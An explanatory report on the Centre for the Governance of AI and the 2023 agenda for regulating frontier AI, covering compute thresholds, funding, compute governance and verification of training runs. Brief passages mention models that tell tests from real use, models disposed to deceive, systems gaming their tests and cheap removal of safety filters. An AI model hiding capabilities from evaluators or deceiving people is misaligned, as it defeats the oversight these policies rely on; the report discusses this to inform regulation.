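# The Oxford AI governance researchers and the 2023 agenda for regulating frontier AI

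## What the 2023 agenda for regulating frontier AI contained

During 2023, governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union began to treat the most capable general-purpose AI models as a class of technology that needs its own rules. Until then, most AI policy had dealt with particular applications, such as hiring tools or credit scores. Several of the people who argued for the change had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group founded in 2018 within the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which became an independent non-profit in 2021. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for models that might endanger public safety. These proposals and similar ones rest on a few technical ideas.

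### Models, compute and tests

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Developers make a foundation model by feeding huge quantities of text, images or other data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the numbers that record these strengths, which are called the model's weights. The longest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and further rounds of training then refine the model.

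GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (learned numbers such as weights) and could passably do many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do. Such a model is difficult to regulate because its developer cannot list in advance what people will do with it, or even everything it will be able to do.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations per second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American proposals, would occupy about 10,000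 of these chips for a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly because training compute has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the 2026 safety report on the legal blog Inside Privacy. An undated count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the lower threshold that the EU chose.

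Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, at little cost, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it. Heim and Koessler, both at GovAI when they wrote, recommend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They consider it a rough guide to what a model can do and a rougher one to the harm it might cause.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Developers of other models keep the weights on their own servers and let people send requests through a website or a programming interface. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and nobody monitors what people do with them on private machines. Safeguards are also easier to remove. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), which shares its main title with the July 2023 paper, cites a study that found less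 than $200 worth of technical resources was enough to remove the safety filters from one of Meta's open models. But open weights also benefit research, as well as companies and countries that could never afford to train a leading model themselves.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how it fails. Dangerous capability evaluations look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Another is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with an alternative such as an ordinary internet connection. Failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one, because the testers may have missed the prompt that would have revealed it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests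 from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

An AI law can regulate how people use the technology or regulate the model itself. Before 2023, the main European and British plans started with how people use it.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the first draft of the EU's AI Act, sorted applications into four levels of risk. The Commission's announcement, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, listed "social scoring" by governments as banned and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Chatbots were in a lower level, and their users only had to know that they were dealing with a machine, according to extracts reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The draft did not regulate spam filters or video games.

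Britain took the same approach in March 2023. One section of the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* was headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". Ministers reasoned that a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would each apply five general principles in their own field. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. It proposed no special rules for large language models.

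Many of the harms in the white paper were already familiar to those regulators. For example, a lender's AI tool trained on biased data might offer people different terms according to race or gender, or devices in the home might record conversations. The Equality Act 2010 and data protection law covered some of these harms, and the government's main worry was that the coverage was patchy and hard for companies to follow. The white paper also discussed cyber attacks and foundation models, which ministers had decided to address by regulating how AI was used.

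That scheme doesn't suit foundation models well, because the same model may run the clothes shop's chatbot, the diagnostic tool and products nobody has thought of yet. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that rules for particular sectors were valuable, but expected them to miss some of the most serious dangers. Criminals and hostile states are harder to regulate than a hospital or a bank, and a thief can steal a model's weights before the developer releases it.

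*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each approach. A model that is disposed to deceive people acquires that disposition in training, and its users generally cannot detect or fix it. Rules on use also affect a great many people. Under HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

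Regulating models avoids burdening their users, but it requires a way to decide which models to cover, and compute has become a less reliable guide. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many leading ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example any that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Models like o1-mini are a serious objection to compute thresholds but a much weaker one to regulating upstream, since Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme also places duties on developers before anyone uses the model.

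A country can use more than one of these approaches. Anderljung and Korinek point to aviation, where the American regulator approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it, how it must be maintained and where it may land.

### The six proposals

The 2023 agenda consists of six linked proposals.

1. A separate legal class for the most capable models. The July 2023 paper's name for them was frontier AI: highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The purpose is to put heavy duties on a few developers and spare everyone else.
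2. Compute thresholds. A model whose training compute exceeds a set amount falls into the class, so that developer and regulator both know before training starts whether the duties apply.
3. Reporting to government. Developers disclose what they are training, how they protect it from theft and what their tests have found, which lets officials see a risk coming while there is time to act.
4. Testing before release, with outside scrutiny. The tests should catch dangerous capabilities while the developer can still hold the model back, and the outsiders are there so that no company marks its own work.
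5. A state body able to test models. Its purpose is to give government technical knowledge of its own, so that officials need not take a company's word.
6. Licensing. A developer must have government permission before deploying a model, or even before training it, so that the state can stop a dangerous model in advance instead of punishing somebody afterwards.

The proposals depend on one another. A licensing authority needs test results to judge an application, and neither testing nor reporting can be compulsory until the law defines which models it covers. But some proposals would burden companies much more than others. Reporting requires some paperwork and disclosure, while licensing lets the state veto a company's main product. A government can adopt the first five proposals without licensing, so a reporting rule is poor evidence that it accepts the case for licences.

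Even the people most associated with the six proposals did not support them all equally. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold in an appendix, but said they had no definite recommendation. They discussed licensing as one option, suitable only for the riskiest activities, and thought it might be excessive for the models of the time. They said little about a state testing body, only that experts from government agencies could join the outside testers and that governments should help build up testing organisations. By January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek had a firmer proposal for a new federal regulator that would draw on the recently announced US AI Safety Institute.

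The agenda covered only part of AI policy. It offered little, for example, to a job applicant rejected by a biased program. "Frontier AI Regulation," published in July 2023, presented its rules as an addition to work on the harms of existing systems, and called that work urgent too.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The British white paper appeared on 29 March 2023, and public letters about the risks of AI came out in March and May. On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. In July Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, and seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

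A British white paper declined to make special rules for language models, and seven months later Britain held a summit on frontier models. The Oxford researchers could have contributed to this change in three ways. They may have originated the agenda, in which case its elements should appear in their writing before they appear elsewhere. They may have brought ideas that other people also held into governments and companies, which would have left evidence in jobs, advice and drafts. Or they may have supplied the wording for something that was coming anyway once ChatGPT had alarmed politicians.

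The idea of licensing AI was in circulation ten months before ChatGPT. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from January 2022 in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The poll does not show who introduced the idea. Compute thresholds may have a different history, so different people may deserve credit for each proposal.

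## How the Oxford centre was built, 2016 to 2024

GovAI traces its origins to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale University in 2016. Allan Dafoe, who later founded GovAI, taught political science at Yale and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to the speaker's note in *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's announcement of a talk at Stanford. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was one of the Yale group's first members.

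The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set up FHI in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave to Oxford. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that the institute first worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human beings and turned towards AI in the early 2010s. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* warned that machines much cleverer than people might be humanity's last invention. Staff at FHI did not have to teach, and they faced less and less pressure to publish in academic journals.

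A Governance of AI Program started at Oxford in 2017, and in 2018 Dafoe, by then an associate professor there, founded GovAI within FHI. GovAI's report for that year listed five full-time researchers, plus visiting affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Two recent recruits, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, managed its projects. Anderljung was later the first author of the July 2023 paper, and Leung was a co-author.

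The group's early publications dealt mostly with forecasting and international security. They included a survey of machine-learning researchers on when they expected AI to outperform people, a study of China's AI strategy, and a report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, which more than 50 news outlets covered.

### Dafoe's research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out what he thought the new field should study. He wrote for people who already prioritised extreme risks, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. He asked them to suppose that a leading AI company expects, within six to 24 months, to build systems that surpass people at tasks such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. For Dafoe, AI governance meant preparing for that situation and others with equally high stakes.

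He saw four ways AI could lead to catastrophe. It could make a totalitarian state almost impossible to overthrow, or tempt a great power into war. Superhuman systems might pursue goals at odds with human values. Competition might also force everybody to sacrifice what they cared about in order to keep up.

Dafoe divided the research into three clusters and compared them to aspects of building a city. He likened the "technical landscape" to the price and strength of steel, "AI politics" to the conflicts between developers, residents and businesses, and "ideal governance" to the master plan.

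The technical questions were about what AI would be able to do, when, and whether its abilities would arrive gradually or many at once. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure the inputs to AI development for each important company and country, and he listed these as computing power, talent, data, insight and money. He also wanted to know how much safety precautions would add to the cost of developing a system. If they added 1 to 10 percent, the world could probably manage without radical new institutions, but if they cost more than the development itself, governing AI would be much harder.

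Under politics, Dafoe asked how AI would affect surveillance, inequality and employment, and whether governments would take control of AI research for reasons of national security. He was especially concerned about an international race. He wanted researchers to check whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, since a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to be less careful. He also listed conditions that would make an agreement between rivals more likely, such as a quick and public way to verify that everyone is complying.

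Dafoe admitted that ideal governance was the least developed cluster. It covered which values different societies could agree on and which institutions would protect them. One difficulty was that a body strong enough to shut down dangerous AI projects might itself become tyrannical.

The agenda contained rough forms of three of the six proposals of 2023:

- **A separate class for the most capable models.** Dafoe concentrated on "advanced AI", by which he meant systems much more capable and dangerous than those of 2018. He did not turn this into a legal category.
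- **Testing with outside scrutiny.** He asked whether outsiders would be able to tell that a system was safe, and warned that an intelligent system might learn to game its tests.
- **An official body.** He thought an international agency that set safety standards was almost certainly worth pursuing. Stronger versions would check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, or even develop the most dangerous technology themselves. This is a long way from a national laboratory that tests companies' models.

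Dafoe's chapters on technology and politics contain no compute threshold, duty to report to government or licence. He discusses compute there as something to measure and as an asset that somebody might restrict. He gives domestic regulation about half a page, in a passage on public opinion, where he worries that alarmed voters could push politicians into overreacting.

The document is a list of research questions, so these gaps are weak evidence of what Dafoe would have supported. But they mean that the more specific parts of the 2023 agenda came from later work or from other people.

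### Leaving the university

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The university told GovAI that he could not hold both posts, and that the group's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit.

GovAI's leaders had already considered setting up a separate organisation, because the administrative overheads would be much lower and most of the group's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. FHI was also under a hiring freeze, so a group that wanted to grow had little reason to stay. GovAI announced its relaunch on 28 October 2021.

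Dafoe was originally going to co-lead the new organisation while working at DeepMind, which would have meant that an AI company employed a leader of a group studying the regulation of such companies. By the relaunch, Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe had become president, with an advisory role. GovAI said it did not accept money from private companies, and it planned for people to recuse themselves from decisions where they had a clear conflict of interest.

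GovAI remained close to FHI after leaving the university. It had its offices in the same Oxford building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Garfinkel still headed FHI's own AI governance team. The new non-profit relied on a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, an established charity that took legal responsibility for it and handled its money. In the spring of 2024 GovAI was still preparing to separate from Effective Ventures, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*. By then its team had grown from about ten people at the relaunch to 25.

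### The closure of FHI

Meanwhile, FHI was shrinking. In late 2020 the university froze its hiring and fundraising. The university occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze, but by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Many staff blamed the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of. One administrator found that it took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

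Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that philosophers at the faculty cared about papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

Some former staff thought FHI had made things worse for itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly one of its senior staff, wrote that it constantly suffered heavily for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young scholars, resigned in August 2021 in a letter to Bostrom, criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. FHI had also asked its largest donor to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received.

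In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 in which he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic was likely to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its final statement, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. Oxford said only that it regularly reviewed how it organised research and had decided to close the institute. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

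The freeze began two years before the email became public, which supports an administrative explanation. Hostility to the subject seems less likely, because the same faculty kept the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with similar interests. But the evidence is one-sided. FHI's people spoke to Ough at length, while the chair of the faculty declined to comment, and Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website.

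### Who paid

Most of the money came from a few philanthropic funders with ties to effective altruism. The largest was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The figures below for the years up to July 2022 come from EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and the rest come from GovAI's annual reports.

| Date | Recipient | Funder | Sum |
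|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |
| 2018 | GovAI | Future of Life Institute | $276,000 |
| 2018 | GovAI, with the political scientist Baobao Zhang | Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund | $250,000 |
| Up to July 2022 | GovAI | Open Philanthropy | nearly $3 million |
| Up to July 2022 | GovAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $600,000 |
| Up to July 2022 | GovAI | Effective Altruism Funds | over $170,000 |
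| 2023 | GovAI | all donors | $4.2 million |

The £13.3 million was for all of FHI over three years. Much of it depended on successful hiring, so the 2020 freeze may have cost the institute some of the money.

Open Philanthropy gave about four fifths of the money GovAI received from its three listed funders up to July 2022. In 2023 GovAI also received large donations from the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. It spent $3.9 million that year, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors. In spring 2024 it expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its costs for two years, and planned to hire a fundraiser to find other donors.

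### Fellows, visitors and co-authors

GovAI regards training people as half of its mission, alongside research. Its main entry route is a three-month fellowship in which people new to the field do a supervised research project, get career advice and meet people who already work on AI policy. The first group had four fellows. GovAI took 12 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. It also offers one-year posts for research scholars, and took on 13 scholars between the start of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

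Lennart Heim, who worked on compute, arrived at the centre as a winter fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then a member of staff, and left for the think tank RAND, all in about two years.

According to GovAI, its former fellows mainly joined governments (including the UK AI Safety Institute), think tanks (such as RAND and the AI Now Institute) and AI companies (including Google DeepMind and OpenAI). It does not say how many joined each type of employer. One of the first research scholars went on to lead a team at the British think tank Demos, another ran a large project at RAND, and a third founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. Two of the three core staff whose departures GovAI's report describes went to the AI company Anthropic.

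In 2026 GovAI listed 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, including former staff and outside collaborators. By a rough count, at least ten worked at think tanks or policy institutes, four at Google DeepMind and one in the British government. They may not be typical of former fellows, because they had kept up a connection with GovAI.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside analysis, covered more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including GovAI's. It found that over 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship, so some fellows were moving between training programmes rather than into permanent jobs.

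Joint papers connected people who never worked in the same office. GovAI's researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 publications between January 2023 and March 2024, and one report on open-weight models had 22 authors. GovAI's work on "cooperative AI", which concerns how AI systems and people can work together, led to the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) names Dafoe as chair. Two of the other four trustees, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, co-wrote the July 2023 paper.

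In 2023 GovAI also lent staff to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology while the government prepared the Bletchley summit and set up its AI Safety Institute.

### What "Oxford" means

The group was part of the University of Oxford from 2017 to 2021. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July 2023, two years after the group left, so it was not a university publication. Individual ties to Oxford remained. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper, led GovAI's work on international governance and also co-directed the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to One World Trust's *ai and work*.

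Many close collaborators worked elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh moved from FHI to Cambridge, where he directs a programme on AI, and now sits on GovAI's board. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is a GovAI affiliate and co-wrote the July 2023 paper. Seger, a former GovAI research scholar, compiled *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (2024) as background reading for a roundtable that GovAI held with Demos. In June 2025 GovAI itself moved from Oxford to a new office in London.

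"Oxford" is a fair name for a network of people who had worked at FHI or GovAI or had close ties to them, wherever they worked later. The July 2023 paper had 24 authors, nine of whom were already on GovAI's list of staff and affiliates when it relaunched in 2021. Some of the other 15 had long careers in law, computer science or government.

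## The case for governing AI through computing power, 2018 to 2023

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe listed computing power as one of several inputs to AI that researchers should measure. Over the next five years, researchers at Oxford and elsewhere came to see it as the input that governments could most easily control. They used the term "compute governance" for steering AI development through control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres.

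AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled staff and compute. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) contrasts compute with data and algorithms, which sit on hard drives and are easy to copy. Advanced chips are physical objects that several people can't use at once, and only a few companies supply them.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the argument most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They thought compute was easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

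AI supercomputers are hard to hide. One may contain tens of thousands of chips, draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and fill a building the size of several football fields. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the largest class. An owner could still put a supercomputer underground, and satellite pictures don't show what a data centre's chips are computing.

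Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, for example by unplugging it. Nobody can control access to a published algorithm this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each type runs. They have no comparable measure of a researcher's talent.

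Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the best chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to this supply chain can't quickly replace it.

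Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

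These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the rows overlap. Chips are easy to track partly because so few factories make them.

Control over chips is useful mainly if developers need many of them to build leading models, and the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. AI chips for data centres made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a government could regulate them without regulating phones, laptops and games consoles.

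### Who developed the idea

Much of the early work came from outside Oxford. Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that most accounts of AI's effects on society had neglected hardware. Governments regard chip supply chains as important to national security, so their trade and industrial policies directly affect the hardware AI depends on. Sastry and colleagues credit Hwang as one of the first to draw attention to the subject.

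*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an April 2020 report, had dozens of authors from companies, universities and think tanks. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was the first author, and Dafoe, Leung and Anderljung of GovAI were among the others. The report recommended that industry and academics develop security features for AI chips, that AI labs measure in great detail the compute used in a single project, and that governments buy more compute for academics so they could check companies' claims. These proposals were meant to help developers prove their claims about their systems, and did not include a legal limit on training.

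In *Compute governance and conclusions*, Heim (2021) wrote up some 300 hours of research he had done for a Stanford programme on existential risks before joining GovAI. Heim, an electrical engineer by training, gave three reasons why compute might be governable: data centres take up a lot of space, they need a lot of energy and water, and few companies supply the chips. He credited these points to a list of research ideas that Anderljung and Alexis Carlier had published earlier that year, so GovAI had part of the argument before Heim arrived. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, later described him as the leader of GovAI's compute work.

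GovAI was an important contributor to compute governance, but it shared the work with an AI company and several other universities. Yonadav Shavit, who worked out in 2023 how inspectors might verify compliance with rules on AI training, was at Harvard. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2024, though Shavit had cited it as concurrent work in March 2023. Five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, five at GovAI or the University of Oxford, four at Cambridge and five elsewhere.

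### What governments could do with compute

A government could use compute to find out who is training large models, direct resources to particular projects, or enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of their suggestions, if any, were desirable.

Finding out who is training what requires the least intervention. Most developers rent chips from a few cloud companies, which already count each customer's hours for billing. Governments could require these companies to check the identity of very large customers and report very large jobs, and could keep an international register of chip sales. A cloud company can learn something about a job without reading the customer's data. Chips running a model for the public need constant internet traffic, whereas chips training a model usually read data stored on site.

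Officials could also change who gets compute, for example by subsidising it for universities, poorer countries or research on defences against cyber attacks. A far more ambitious idea was a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them faster or slower, much as a central bank manages the money supply. The authors warned that this would be very expensive and might give policymakers too much power.

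The simplest way to enforce a rule is for a cloud company to cut off a customer who breaks it. Other methods would require new chips. A chip might stop working unless a regulator renewed its digital licence, or it might exchange data at full speed with only a limited number of other chips, which would make large clusters impractical. Engineers could also design chips so that a big training run needed approval from several parties, as some nuclear weapons do. Sastry and colleagues called such mechanisms highly speculative. A hacker might take over a regulator's power to disable chips, and an oppressive government might misuse it.

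They therefore proposed that rules exempt consumer hardware and that regulators review any threshold at least once a year. They also proposed that governments use compute controls only against harms so large that punishing somebody afterwards would be inadequate.

### Shavit's plan for verification

A reporting rule relies on companies to tell the truth. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could check that a company, or another country, had not secretly trained a forbidden model. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The system had to withstand government hackers, and developers had to be able to keep their data and models confidential. It works as follows:

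1. An international body monitors the factories that make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023, and keeps a directory of who owns each AI chip.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It also records a hash of this copy, a short code that serves as a fingerprint. The timing has to be random, or a cheat could load fake weights just before each copy.
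3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the model from along the way. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
4. The two sides then test the transcript on a set of computers that they both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. They repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that each one leads to roughly the next saved version. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. If the transcript is genuine, a program checks whether the run broke the rules, for example by using too much compute or forbidden data.
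5. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They compare serial numbers with the directory, match the logged hashes to the developer's transcripts, and look for signs of physical tampering.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a forbidden run used 5 percent of a company's chips and left evidence on each of them. The chance that none of *s* randomly chosen chips holds evidence is 0.95^*s*, so inspectors who check 45 chips have a 90 percent chance of catching the company. Shavit's own formula also accounts for chips that happened to save no copy during the period.

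Large training runs are easier to catch because they need more chips or more time. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that inspectors would have to take about 24,000 samples a year to detect runs the size of GPT-3's, but only about 60 to detect runs slightly above 10^26 FLOP. To catch runs of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million chips, they would need about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

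The staffing looks realistic, but nobody had a reliable method for the fourth step. Researchers had already found ways to fake the evidence in existing schemes for proving who trained a model. Shavit's problem is harder, because the cheat knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original training. There was also no dependable on-chip method for telling AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Shavit presented the plan as a set of problems for others to solve, and it was not ready to support a treaty in 2023. A domestic reporting law needs much less technical verification, since a government can fine companies and question their staff.

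### The arithmetic of a threshold

Either kind of rule needs a number. For most language models, training compute is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

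GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is more than 300 times that amount.

A cluster that delivers 10^19 useful FLOP per second would take about 116 days to perform 10^26 FLOP and under 12 days to perform 10^25. It could repeat GPT-3's training in less than nine hours. The cluster would need about 34,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 30 percent of their peak speed. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost about $70 million, based on an estimate of rental prices they considered optimistic.

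The compute needed for a particular ability falls as algorithms improve. Suppose it halves every year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 5 × 10^25 next year and 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would no longer cover it, although the model would be just as capable and perhaps just as dangerous.

Lawmakers could halve the threshold every year as well. It would then keep covering models with the same ability, but would reach the size of GPT-3's training run in a little over eight years. The compute a dollar buys also doubles about every 2.1 years, according to an estimate Heim and Koessler cite. At those rates, a training run at the threshold would by then cost about $14,000 instead of $70 million, and rules meant for a few rich companies would apply to university students.

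A fixed threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. To keep the number of covered models small, a law could set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. The threshold would then rise as the largest models grew.

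Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger lawmakers have in mind. If they're worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should generally fall as algorithms improve. If they're worried about unknown abilities in the most advanced models, it should rise as those models advance. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold needn't fall as fast as algorithms improve if society gets better at coping with the risks, for example because defenders also use AI.

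### Whether compute tracks risk

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, scores for the best models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. But training compute depends on more than the number of parameters. By the formula above, a model with a twentieth of the parameters needs as much compute if its developer trains it on 20 times as many tokens. These examples show that small models are improving quickly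 but are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they first appear.

Some of Hooker's other objections are harder to answer. Governments had not explained why they chose thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26. Two models that used the same compute count as equally risky, even if only one had safety training. The rules also left loopholes, because they included no method for counting a product built from several models.

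The lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, had two problems. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training material.

Hooker recommended a threshold that would adjust automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index combining several measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made similar suggestions to policymakers.

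Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for. They agreed that compute tracks risk only loosely and indirectly, because more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. But they wanted to use the threshold only as a first filter, and to test a model's abilities to help decide which safeguards it needs.

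They thought those tests couldn't replace the threshold, because nobody can test a model before it is trained and a company might design a model to do badly on the tests. Regulators in other fields use rough filters too. EU law, for instance, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society.

Using compute as a filter is a good answer to the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, because their developers have to do some reporting and testing and can then show that the models are safe. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which a regulator would have no reason to look at. Heim and Koessler would rely partly on other laws to deal with these.

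The seriousness of that gap depends on which models pose new dangers first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones, but points out that the leading language models have consistently been trained with the most compute. If that continues, a threshold will catch most new dangers when they first appear, though it may miss smaller models that pose the same dangers a few years later.

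### Compute after training, and training in many places

Developers can also spend compute on inference, or running a finished model. They can let it reason step by step before it answers, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. A threshold for training compute doesn't count any of this compute. Hooker cites research in which a group of such improvements had the same effect as using five to 20 times as much training compute.

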